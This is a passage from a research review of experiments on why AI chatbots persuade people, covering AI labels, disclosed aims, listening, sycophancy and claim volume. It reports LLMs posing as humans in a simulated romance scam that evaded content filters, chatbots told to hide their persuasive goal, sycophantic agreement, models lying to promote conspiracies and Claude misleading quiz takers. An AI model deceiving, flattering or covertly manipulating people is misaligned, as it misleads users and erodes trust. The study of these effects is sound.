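The researchers never told participants outright that the expert was human, and only 45 percent of those in the expert group later wrote as if they had talked to a person. Another 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. An expert who corrects errors may also seem fairly disinterested already, which would leave little suspicion for a machine to avoid. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of persuasion can work without people being told they are talking to a machine, but it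 is weaker evidence about how a machine compares with a person who has an obvious stake.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to help in their COVID-19 experiment. They recruited people who had negative attitudes to the vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The LLM Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them for three rounds, either openly as an AI or posing as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group talked to the model about the fire service.

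Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when participants knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a human. Participants also rated the AI about half a standard deviation less neutral than the supposed human, and saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to decide. The machine heuristic predicts the opposite. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) similarly predicts that people will feel their freedom is more threatened when an AI contacts them during an election campaign than when a human does, because an AI seems the wrong kind of agent for the job.

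Some of Ballot's participants applied the heuristic. Among those who knew they were debating an AI, people who thought better of machines as discussion partners changed their minds more (r = 0.33). On average, though, the heuristic gave the AI no advantage. Partners labelled as human were more persuasive, and perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about two thirds of the difference. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, so being persuaded may have made their partner seem fairer. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human, which may have left a more trusting group. Trainees and students are also among the least threatening human opponents.

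Boissin and Ballot used very similar methods but got different results. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is a more personal subject, and that people have become warier of LLMs. If growing wariness is the reason, any benefit of seeming neutral could disappear as people gain experience with LLMs.

### What happens when people learn the machine's aim?

Researchers can also tell people that a machine has a slant or a goal and see whether it becomes less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that its training data leaned toward sources favouring the party they opposed.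 The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, a founder of the company that makes ChatGPT, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share of participants who fully reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. Transcripts showed that warned participants wrote and argued more, so they did not simply disengage. Perceived neutrality therefore accounted for some of ChatGPT's influence, but more than two thirds of that influence remained despite the warning. A drawback of the warning was that it helped people hold on to a mistaken belief when the speaker was trying to tell the truth.

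*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between disclosing what a speaker is and disclosing its goal. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because an AI had been persuasive on them in earlier research. The chatbot's instructions were to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing this goal.

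The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds and a banner throughout the chat. The last group saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The warning also named the policy the chatbot would promote and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about participants' groups, so it could not adapt to them.

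| Disclosure | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | Feeling of having been deceived (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.1% | 1.78 |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% | 1.74 |
| AI label and persuasive aim | 6.3 | 15.5% | 2.02 |

After adjustment for participants' initial opinions, the AI label changed persuasion by only 0.06 points (90 percent interval, −1.97 to 2.08). The reason is probably that almost everyone knew already. In the group with no disclosure, 98 percent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 30 percent even remembered a label that they had never seen. This result therefore can't show how people would respond if they took the chatbot for a human. (The labels that Gallegos and colleagues tested did change what readers believed about the author, and still made no significant difference.)

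Disclosing the aim as well reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95 percent interval, 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was negative on all 60 policies. About a fifth of participants in this group could not correctly recall the warning. The estimated reduction was 8.6 points for those who took it in. Participants who had read the warning found the conversation more manipulative, looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder, but they were not significantly angrier. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They sent slightly more messages than the group that saw no disclosure, and they didn't leave sooner.

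People evidently had not taken full account of the chatbot's motive until they were told about it, but this doesn't show that they had assumed it had none. Participants who saw no disclosure scored about 4.6 out of 7 on a measure of how aware they had been of a persuasion attempt, and the full disclosure raised this by only 0.6. The researchers had framed every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, which was already a hint. Many participants may have vaguely suspected a motive and done little about it. The chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal may also have put them off more than the goal itself. The card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

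The experiment also had no human persuader. A canvasser might lose just as much influence if voters first read his instructions to hide his purpose. To show that people give machines more benefit of the doubt, an experiment would have to vary both whether listeners think the speaker is human and whether they know the speaker's aim. If disclosing the aim reduced the speaker's influence more when listeners thought it was a machine, that would be good evidence that they had been less suspicious of the machine to begin with.

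### Is it reasonable to see no motive?

The inference is partly right. An LLM has nothing of its own to gain. Someone who confides in it can reasonably expect that it won't think less of her, although a person may later read what she wrote.

People who assume that a machine has no motive to mislead them overlook whoever deployed it. The chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested pursued the goal set in its instructions, and it would do the same for any campaign that used it. Similarly, a taxi company wants to make money even when software sets its fares. Garvey and colleagues call consumers' leniency toward bad offers from an AI a "blind spot" and ask whether companies should exploit it. People are also unlikely to discover the operator's aim from the conversation. In a scan of the 1,500 transcripts, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found one in which the chatbot revealed its assigned strategy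 and five in which it opened by declining to argue for the policy.

A machine can also mislead people without anyone intending it to. If developers train a model to produce answers that users rate highly, it may learn to give pleasing answers when accurate ones would be less welcome. The effect on users is much like that of flattery, but even someone who knew all of the company's intentions would find no motive to mislead her. Disclosing those intentions would not protect her, because the developers may not know that the model has learned to favor pleasing answers.

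## Does a machine earn trust by listening better than a person does?

If most of a machine's advantage comes from how it behaves in conversation, attentiveness is an obvious possible reason. A chatbot answers every message and can ask on Thursday about the interview the user mentioned on Monday. Psychologists call this responsiveness, meaning behaviour that makes another person feel heard, understood and cared about. Like the patience Maynard describes, responsiveness is evidence of goodwill in a friend but not in a scammer's chatbot.

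### A week of texting

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, came closest to testing this question with a simulated romance scam. In the scams they studied, operators pose online as a friend or lover for weeks, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked on contacting targets and winning their trust, and senior staff took over once there was money to extract. One survivor recalled lessons in giving targets "emotional value". All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards described daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages, but none described a scam in which software did all the trust-building.

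The experiment simulated that trust-building stage. Thirty-two volunteers enrolled, most from one university's community, and 22 finished. For seven days they texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an LLM agent posing as a person. Participants believed both were human. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

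Participants then rated both partners, and the LLM scored higher on every scale. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if people in fact trusted the two partners equally. The last column gives a rough size for each gap, as a fraction of how much the gap varied between participants. (These sizes are worked back from the p-values, assuming two-sided tests.)

| Scale | What a typical item asks | p-value | Approximate size of gap |
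|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Would this partner want to listen? | 0.004 | 0.7 |
| Connection | Did the chats make you feel less lonely? | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Reliableness | Would this partner keep a promise? | 0.076 | 0.4 |
| Trust online | Were you comfortable sharing personal details? | 0.085 | 0.4 |
| Overall score | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.6 |

Forty-six percent of participants installed the LLM's app, compared with 18 percent who installed the human's. Participants sent the LLM 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One described the LLM as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say", and another found its company "almost addictive".

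Because the LLM was disguised as a person, the gap reflects how it behaved. A few participants were suspicious at times, and once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. If some participants had half-suspected the truth all week, they would probably have been less warm towards the LLM, and the experiment would understate the effect of its behaviour.

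Whether listening was the cause is less clear. Two of the three items on the emotional trust scale are about whether the partner would want to listen, so a high score is nearly the same as rating the partner a good listener. The overall score also includes the connection items, which measure how pleasant the chats were. The evidence is weaker for reliableness, which is closer to what a fraudster eventually exploits. With 22 people, though, the difference between a gap of 0.7 and one of 0.4 could easily be noise.

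The compliance figures rest on very few people. With 22 participants, rates of 45.5 and 18.2 percent mean that about ten people installed the LLM's app and four installed the human's. Every participant received both requests, so only those who granted one and refused the other provide evidence of a difference between partners. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, six people favoured the LLM and nobody favoured the human. Chance would produce a split that uneven 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven 18 percent of the time. If three, two or one people installed both, the corresponding figures are 7, 11 and 15 percent.

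The difference passes the usual 5 percent significance threshold only in the first of these cases, although Gressel and colleagues call it significant. That case is plausible, since someone who will install an app for one stranger will probably do it for another.

The two requests also differed, since the LLM recommended a productivity app it claimed to have helped improve, while the human recommended a puzzle app. Some participants may have wanted one app more than the other, or seen the LLM's request as a favour to a friend. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants may partly have been trusting the university. The human partners were staff doing this as part of their jobs. Real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence, so the experiment gives little idea of how an LLM would compare with them.

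The share of messages suggests another explanation. People sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the LLM, or between 2.3 and 4 times as many as they sent to the human. They may have written more to the LLM because they felt heard, or they may have grown fond of whichever partner was available to chat. The data would look much the same whether the LLM was a better listener or just more available.

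This kind of trust-building is hard to detect from outside the conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations through three commercial content filters. One filter flagged nearly 19 percent of them, but every flag was a false alarm set off by an innocent remark. The filters screen mostly for hostile language or explicit fraud, which a week of kind messages doesn't contain.

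### Feeling heard

Single replies allow a cleaner test than a week of chat. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, an AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, and the AI was also better at detecting emotions. The researchers suggest that practical advice may do less to make someone feel heard, and many people offer such advice when a friend is upset.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who received correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by the AI and by the humans. When the AI's identity was disguised, its replies made people feel more heard than the humans' replies did, but labelling them as AI reduced that feeling by about the same amount.

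Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht found that outside readers judged AI replies more compassionate than even those of human experts. But those readers weren't the ones in distress, and rating a reply is different from relying on whoever wrote it.

In nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) used an AI to write all of the empathic replies and varied only the stated author. Participants rated the same replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which replies labelled as human seemed less empathic the more readers believed that an AI had edited them.

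The likely reason is that people want sympathy from someone who can feel it. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that support works because the giver can feel, care and be emotionally invested in the relationship, and people see AI as unable to do these things. "That must have been awful" is comforting partly because it shows that somebody cares. Readers who learn that nobody does can still admire the wording, but they lose some of the comfort.

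An AI label can also make people trust the content of advice less. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an experiment with about 1,050 people, readers rated identical advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when it carried an AI label, but just as easy to understand. Advice from "human + AI" was rated no better than advice from an AI alone. These results fit the earlier finding that the label hurts most on subjects that feel personal, as medicine does. They also suggest that people's doubts about a machine's sympathy are partly tied to their doubts about its facts.

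Many people avoid the machine when they have a choice. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people still prefer human empathy even in some cases where they rate the AI's empathy higher or have to wait for a person. People lose that choice when a scammer passes a machine off as a person.

Some of the benefit may also come from talking rather than the reply. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht cite earlier research in which 25 minutes of emotional disclosure helped people whether they thought they were confiding in an AI or a human. If so, someone could feel better after a conversation and credit a partner who contributed very little.

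### Closeness without listening

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied 492 students in Germany. Each took part in what looked like a live exchange, in which participant and partner answered the same question, read each other's answers and moved on to the next. In reality, human volunteers or the LLM PaLM 2, writing as fictional students, had prepared the partner's answers in advance, so the partner couldn't listen or react to anything the participant wrote.

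Participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to a real person when the questions were personal, such as one about their most treasured memory. On a nine-step scale of overlapping circles, closeness averaged 4.48 after the AI's answers and 3.85 after the human ones. With small-talk questions, it averaged 3.82 for the AI and 4.33 for the human, though that difference could have been due to chance.

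The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure than the human ones, as measured by counting words about the self, emotions and other people. They were not significantly longer, so length doesn't explain the AI's advantage. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more (r = 0.24), and they disclosed more in return. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back on emotional subjects because a stranger might mock them or misuse what they say, which is not a risk for software.

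That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The personal questions involved only six human and six AI partners, and the AI partners disclosed considerably more as a group. The correlation could therefore reflect disclosure or anything else that set the AI's answers apart, such as polish or cheerfulness. The experiment also provides little evidence about trust. The researchers had planned to measure it with a game played for real money, but 47 percent of participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to compare partners.

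Still, the result weakens the case that listening was the main cause of what happened in the week of texting. The LLM there also gradually shared a life story. A machine can produce personal disclosures as easily as attentive questions, and people tend to respond to disclosures with their own. This is useful to a scammer in itself because it brings out private information.

### Does understanding look like competence?

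The experiments so far mostly measured feelings between two partners who were both supposed to be human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied trust in a chatbot that everyone knew was a chatbot. Their 115 participants, mostly students, discussed biology, history, healthy living or relationships with Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

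Competence raised trust far more than warmth did. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale for competence and 0.6 for warmth. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's warmth and competence changed by similar amounts, 2.8 and 3.0 points, so a larger change in competence is unlikely to explain the difference. Only warmth made the chatbot seem more human. Most of the gain in trust came from leaving the lowest setting, so a moderately friendly chatbot was about as trusted as a very friendly one.

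Affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust. Cognitive empathy raised trust by about 0.5 points, but this may have been because the chatbot seemed more competent rather than because it seemed to understand people. The replies written to show more cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.8 points and perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.3. In the other half of the experiment, trust rose by nearly 0.8 points for each point of perceived competence, so the extra competence would predict about 0.6 points of trust, enough to account for the whole effect.

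That calculation applies a figure from one group of participants to another, so it is only suggestive. But it helps explain how a machine could earn trust by listening even when nobody thinks it cares. A borrower who explains a messy situation and gets back an accurate summary learns something about the chatbot's ability, but not about whose interest its repayment plan serves.

It may also explain why this experiment and the week of texting had different results. The LLM's lead was clearest on emotional trust among participants who thought they had made a friend, while those who knew they were using a chatbot cared more about how good it was. But Kadambi and colleagues' design included no human partners or opposed interests, so it can't show whether a machine does better than a person on either count.

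### Being agreed with

A person can feel understood because someone has grasped her problem, or because someone has taken her side. Chatbots often take the user's side. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done 49 percent more often than humans did. They also used posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. When the forum had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

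In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Participants whose behaviour it treated as justified were more convinced afterwards that they had been right (by 1.03 points out of 7) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 0.49 points).

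Agreement also raised participants' trust in the AI's ability by 8 percent and their moral trust in it by 9 percent. The questionnaire measured the two separately, and the 2025 version of the paper lists the items, such as "dependable" and "capable" for ability and "truthful" and "has integrity" for moral trust. Participants said they were 13 percent more likely to use the AI again for similar questions, though nobody checked whether they did. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention.

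These gains are modest, and they would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the study compared an AI that approved of everything with one that disapproved of everything. People may have trusted the first one more because it agreed with them, or trusted the second less because it scolded them over a quarrel when it had only their account of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, which was difficult to create partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval.

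Participants don't seem to have seen the sycophantic AI's agreement as flattery. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the 2025 version, they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical AI. In an experiment with written scenarios, sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. A user can rarely look up the answer to a personal conflict, so she has little to check the AI's verdict against except her own opinion, which a sycophantic AI is designed to agree with.

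Another of the scenario experiments gives weak evidence that a friendly tone can partly replace agreement. Some replies had a neutral, machine-like style and others the style of a close friend. Agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the style was neutral, but the estimated gain was close to zero when it was friendly. This may mean that people forgive an adviser who disagrees kindly. The estimate is very uncertain, however, and the friendly style had no detectable effect on how far the advice changed people's view of the conflict.

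In an adversarial setting, the usefulness of sycophancy depends on what the speaker wants. A scammer can agree with almost everything until the final request, but a persuader with an assigned side can't agree with a listener who takes the other side. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* gives the example of a chatbot that praises autonomous vehicles and then drops its arguments when the user says she distrusts them. The chatbot may keep her goodwill, but it has stopped persuading her. A persuader can still praise the listener's good sense while disputing her conclusion, and that kind of flattery may be what matters in political conversations.

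Participants in all three experiments also rated sycophantic replies roughly 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, so a model trained on such ratings could become sycophantic without anyone intending it. If users then trust the model more, their trust is poorly calibrated, because the advice has not improved.

### What the AI label cancels

In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment, honestly labelling the AI's replies cancelled its advantage almost exactly. Other experiments that varied both the behaviour and the label show that this result depends on what the researchers measured. In the table, the behaviour column for Kleinert and colleagues compares AI answers with human answers when both were labelled as human. For Cheng and colleagues, it compares agreeing replies with critical ones. Their scenario experiment had 801 participants, and an AI wrote every reply while the stated author varied.

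| Experiment | Outcome | Change due to behaviour | Change due to AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness (nine steps) | +0.63 | −0.45 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Trust in ability | +0.68 | −0.56 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Moral trust | +0.68 | −1.09 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Belief that one was in the right | +1.55 | None detected |
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | None detected |

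The AI label reduced moral trust by more than agreement had increased it, and roughly offset the gain in trust in the adviser's ability. But it made no detectable difference to what people concluded about their own behaviour. The Jones experiments showed the same gap between trust and influence, as participants followed their LLM advisor despite doubting it.

Kleinert and colleagues conclude in their full title that the AI created more closeness than people did "only when labelled as human". Their averages fit that claim, implying that closeness under an AI label was about 3.7 whether the answers came from the AI or from people. But their test could not rule out that the label lowered closeness equally for both (p = 0.155), so the AI's advantage may have shrunk without vanishing.

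Part of the label's effect may come from how participants themselves behaved. Those who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words rather than 198, and people who wrote less felt less close. Closeness still rose by about one point over the 15 minutes when participants believed their partner was an AI, compared with 1.2 points when they believed it was human. An openly artificial partner starts at a disadvantage but still builds closeness, and a week gives it much more time to do so than 15 minutes.

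A scammer therefore has good reason to hide the machine, because the AI label reduces the closeness and moral trust that a romance scam depends on. A lender or a campaign that admits to using a chatbot gives up much of that closeness and trust, but it may keep most of its influence over people's decisions. Gressel and colleagues did not test a partner whom participants knew to be an AI, so we don't know how many would have installed the app in that case. Judging by the results of Cheng and colleagues, disclosure would probably reduce trust ratings more than installations.

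## Does a machine persuade more because it is faster and never tires?

During the week of texting, participants may have warmed to the LLM partly because it answered whenever they wrote. A machine's apparent tirelessness includes several different strengths. A chatbot has high throughput, meaning it delivers a lot of text or information per unit of time. It is also available at any hour, keeps an even temper when the other person argues, and can press the same case for weeks. Researchers know a good deal about throughput, largely from the experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues pitted AI against expert persuaders, but much less about the other strengths.

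### AI against practised persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, a listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten turns with a partner, and rated the proposal again. Software matched each listener at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told listeners whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information.

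The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the experts among them could prepare in advance.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Won places through a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

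The AI shifted views by about 14 points compared with the control conversations, and the debaters had roughly two thirds of that effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders in the same group typically differed in their effect by less than a point, so even an exceptional debater would be well behind the AI.

In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. Attentive listening may have helped the LLM make friends in the week of texting, but it didn't obviously help people persuade others in these conversations.

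In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

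The donation result shows that the AI's advantage extends to real money, though only to small sums. It is weaker evidence about what causes that advantage, because the AI was instructed to explain what each donation would achieve. This approach had worked well in earlier research, so some of the AI's lead may have come from a good strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how speed affects opinions, but not donations.

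### Slowing the machine down

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI to their second experiment that wrote about as much as a debater and took about as long to reply.

Controlling the length was difficult because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers gave each model a new target every day, using this formula:

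next target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

Suppose the debaters average 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its final average down to 51. In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

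In the same experiment, 43 debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters trailed the full-speed AI by 4.1 points, and the slowed AI trailed it by 4.2. Before coaching, debaters had trailed by 6.0 points in their own experiment (the 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments). Coaching may have helped a little, but the coached debaters only matched the AI that was slowed to their pace.

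This is good evidence that throughput matters, though slowing the AI could have removed its lead even if throughput hadn't produced it. Listeners' ratings make throughput a more convincing explanation. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while their sense that it understood them fell by 6.8 and their enjoyment by 6.4. The largest drops were in the two ratings most closely tied to information, as one would expect if information had given the AI its lead.

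The experiment changed message length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. Length seems more likely, because a listener learns less from a short message however quickly it arrives. The slowed AI kept most of its persuasive power. If the full-speed AI moved listeners by about 14 points, the slowed one moved them by roughly 10.

Some of the humans' disadvantage came from the chat software. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be much faster. Speech might narrow the gap further. A person speaking at a typical 150 words a minute says nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, not far short of the AI's 294. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and acknowledge that people may be more or less persuasive in spoken or face-to-face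 conversation.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI was more persuasive because longer messages can hold more reasons. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 conditions, such as the debaters or a particular AI model, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average effect on opinions (R² = 0.89). The number of claims was measured on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

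The relationship was just as strong among the human conditions alone (0.89) and among the AI conditions alone (0.90), so it doesn't merely reflect machines writing more and persuading more. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly.

Even so, 13 averages can't prove that claims cause persuasion. Persuaders who know a subject well usually make more claims, but they also choose better ones and answer objections more directly. If only their answers to objections changed minds, conditions with well-informed persuaders would still have more claims and larger effects. Averaging also hides the differences between individual listeners, so a nearly perfect relationship across conditions may be a poor guide to what happens in any one conversation.

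Accurate claims were a weaker predictor (R² = 0.75) than all claims together. With so few conditions, that gap alone is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. But Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at accurate and inaccurate claims separately, and found that both were about equally associated with persuasion and with listeners' sense of having learned a lot. Together with the near-zero correlation between a persuader's inaccuracy and listeners' sense of having been lied to, this suggests that listeners generally didn't notice when claims were false. How much misinformation they received depended mainly on the model, since some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

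Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case. Or most claims might do nothing, and a larger number might only improve the odds of including the one that matters to this listener. Listeners might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The effect of correcting a false claim depends on which explanation is right. A correction would slightly weaken a case that rests on many small contributions, but could destroy one that rests on that claim alone. If listeners respond only to quantity, correcting a few claims out of 37 would hardly matter.

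Speed might also leave listeners less time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if this were the explanation, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans'. The researchers contacted listeners again months later and found no sign of faster fading.

### Adding and removing facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already come closer to a causal test by randomly varying the AI's instructions. Nineteen LLMs discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, using one of eight persuasion strategies in each conversation. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to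 use deep canvassing, a method that relies on sustained, respectful conversation, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive (r = 0.76), and each additional claim corresponded to 0.30 points. However, the correlation is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The instructions may also have changed more than the number of claims. For example, a model told to be informative may organise its argument better.

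At 0.30 points per claim, the slowed AI should have lost about 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims. It lost only 4.2, or about 2.6 for each halving of the number of claims. The first few claims in a conversation therefore probably persuade more than the later ones, as the logarithmic scale implies.

A machine can make more use of its speed and volume in a conversation than in a single message. In the 2025 experiments, talking with an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. This may help explain why older comparisons found no advantage for machines. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. Much of the variation between those studies depended on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation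 or wrote a single message.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features from an AI that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. Their two experiments had 2,193 participants. The AI remained about as effective when it announced that it would try to change the participant's mind, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. It lost much of its effect only when it had to persuade without factual evidence or reasoning.

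The AI also remained effective when it had to be brief, although its replies were half as long and made about a third fewer claims. This may be consistent with the slowed AI's loss of persuasive power, because brevity removed a much smaller share of the claims than slowing did. If each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by 2.6 points, losing a third of them would reduce it by only about 1.5 points. The study could easily have missed a loss of this size, because only 137 people talked to the brief AI and the researchers had planned their groups to detect a loss of half the effect.

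The brief AI also had an easier task, because participants had already written down why they believed the theory and the AI could use its few words to answer those reasons. When a belief rests on specific reasons, a few relevant facts may produce most of the persuasive effect. A policy question involves many considerations, and a persuader who doesn't know which ones the listener cares about has more to gain from covering many of them.

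An AI that can make things up never runs out of claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, in which LLMs argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories, probably because few accurate claims support a false conspiracy theory. If so, producing claims quickly is of limited use to a model that must be accurate when it is arguing for something false.

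### Human persuaders with money at stake

In most of these experiments, listeners lost nothing by changing their minds. In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 888 people earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with either the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. A random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might give unhelpful input.

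| | Claude | Human persuader | No persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader toward the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | |
| Followed the persuader toward the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | |
| Answered correctly when the persuader was truthful | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Answered correctly when the persuader was deceptive | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about three times as large when it was misleading people as when it was helping them. Most people would have chosen the right answer anyway, which left a truthful persuader little room to improve on the human rate, so the larger lead doesn't mean that Claude was better at deception than at honest argument. Claude lowered people's earnings by the equivalent of about 1.5 correct answers in a ten-question quiz when instructed to mislead them, and raised their earnings by about 1.2 when instructed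 to be truthful.

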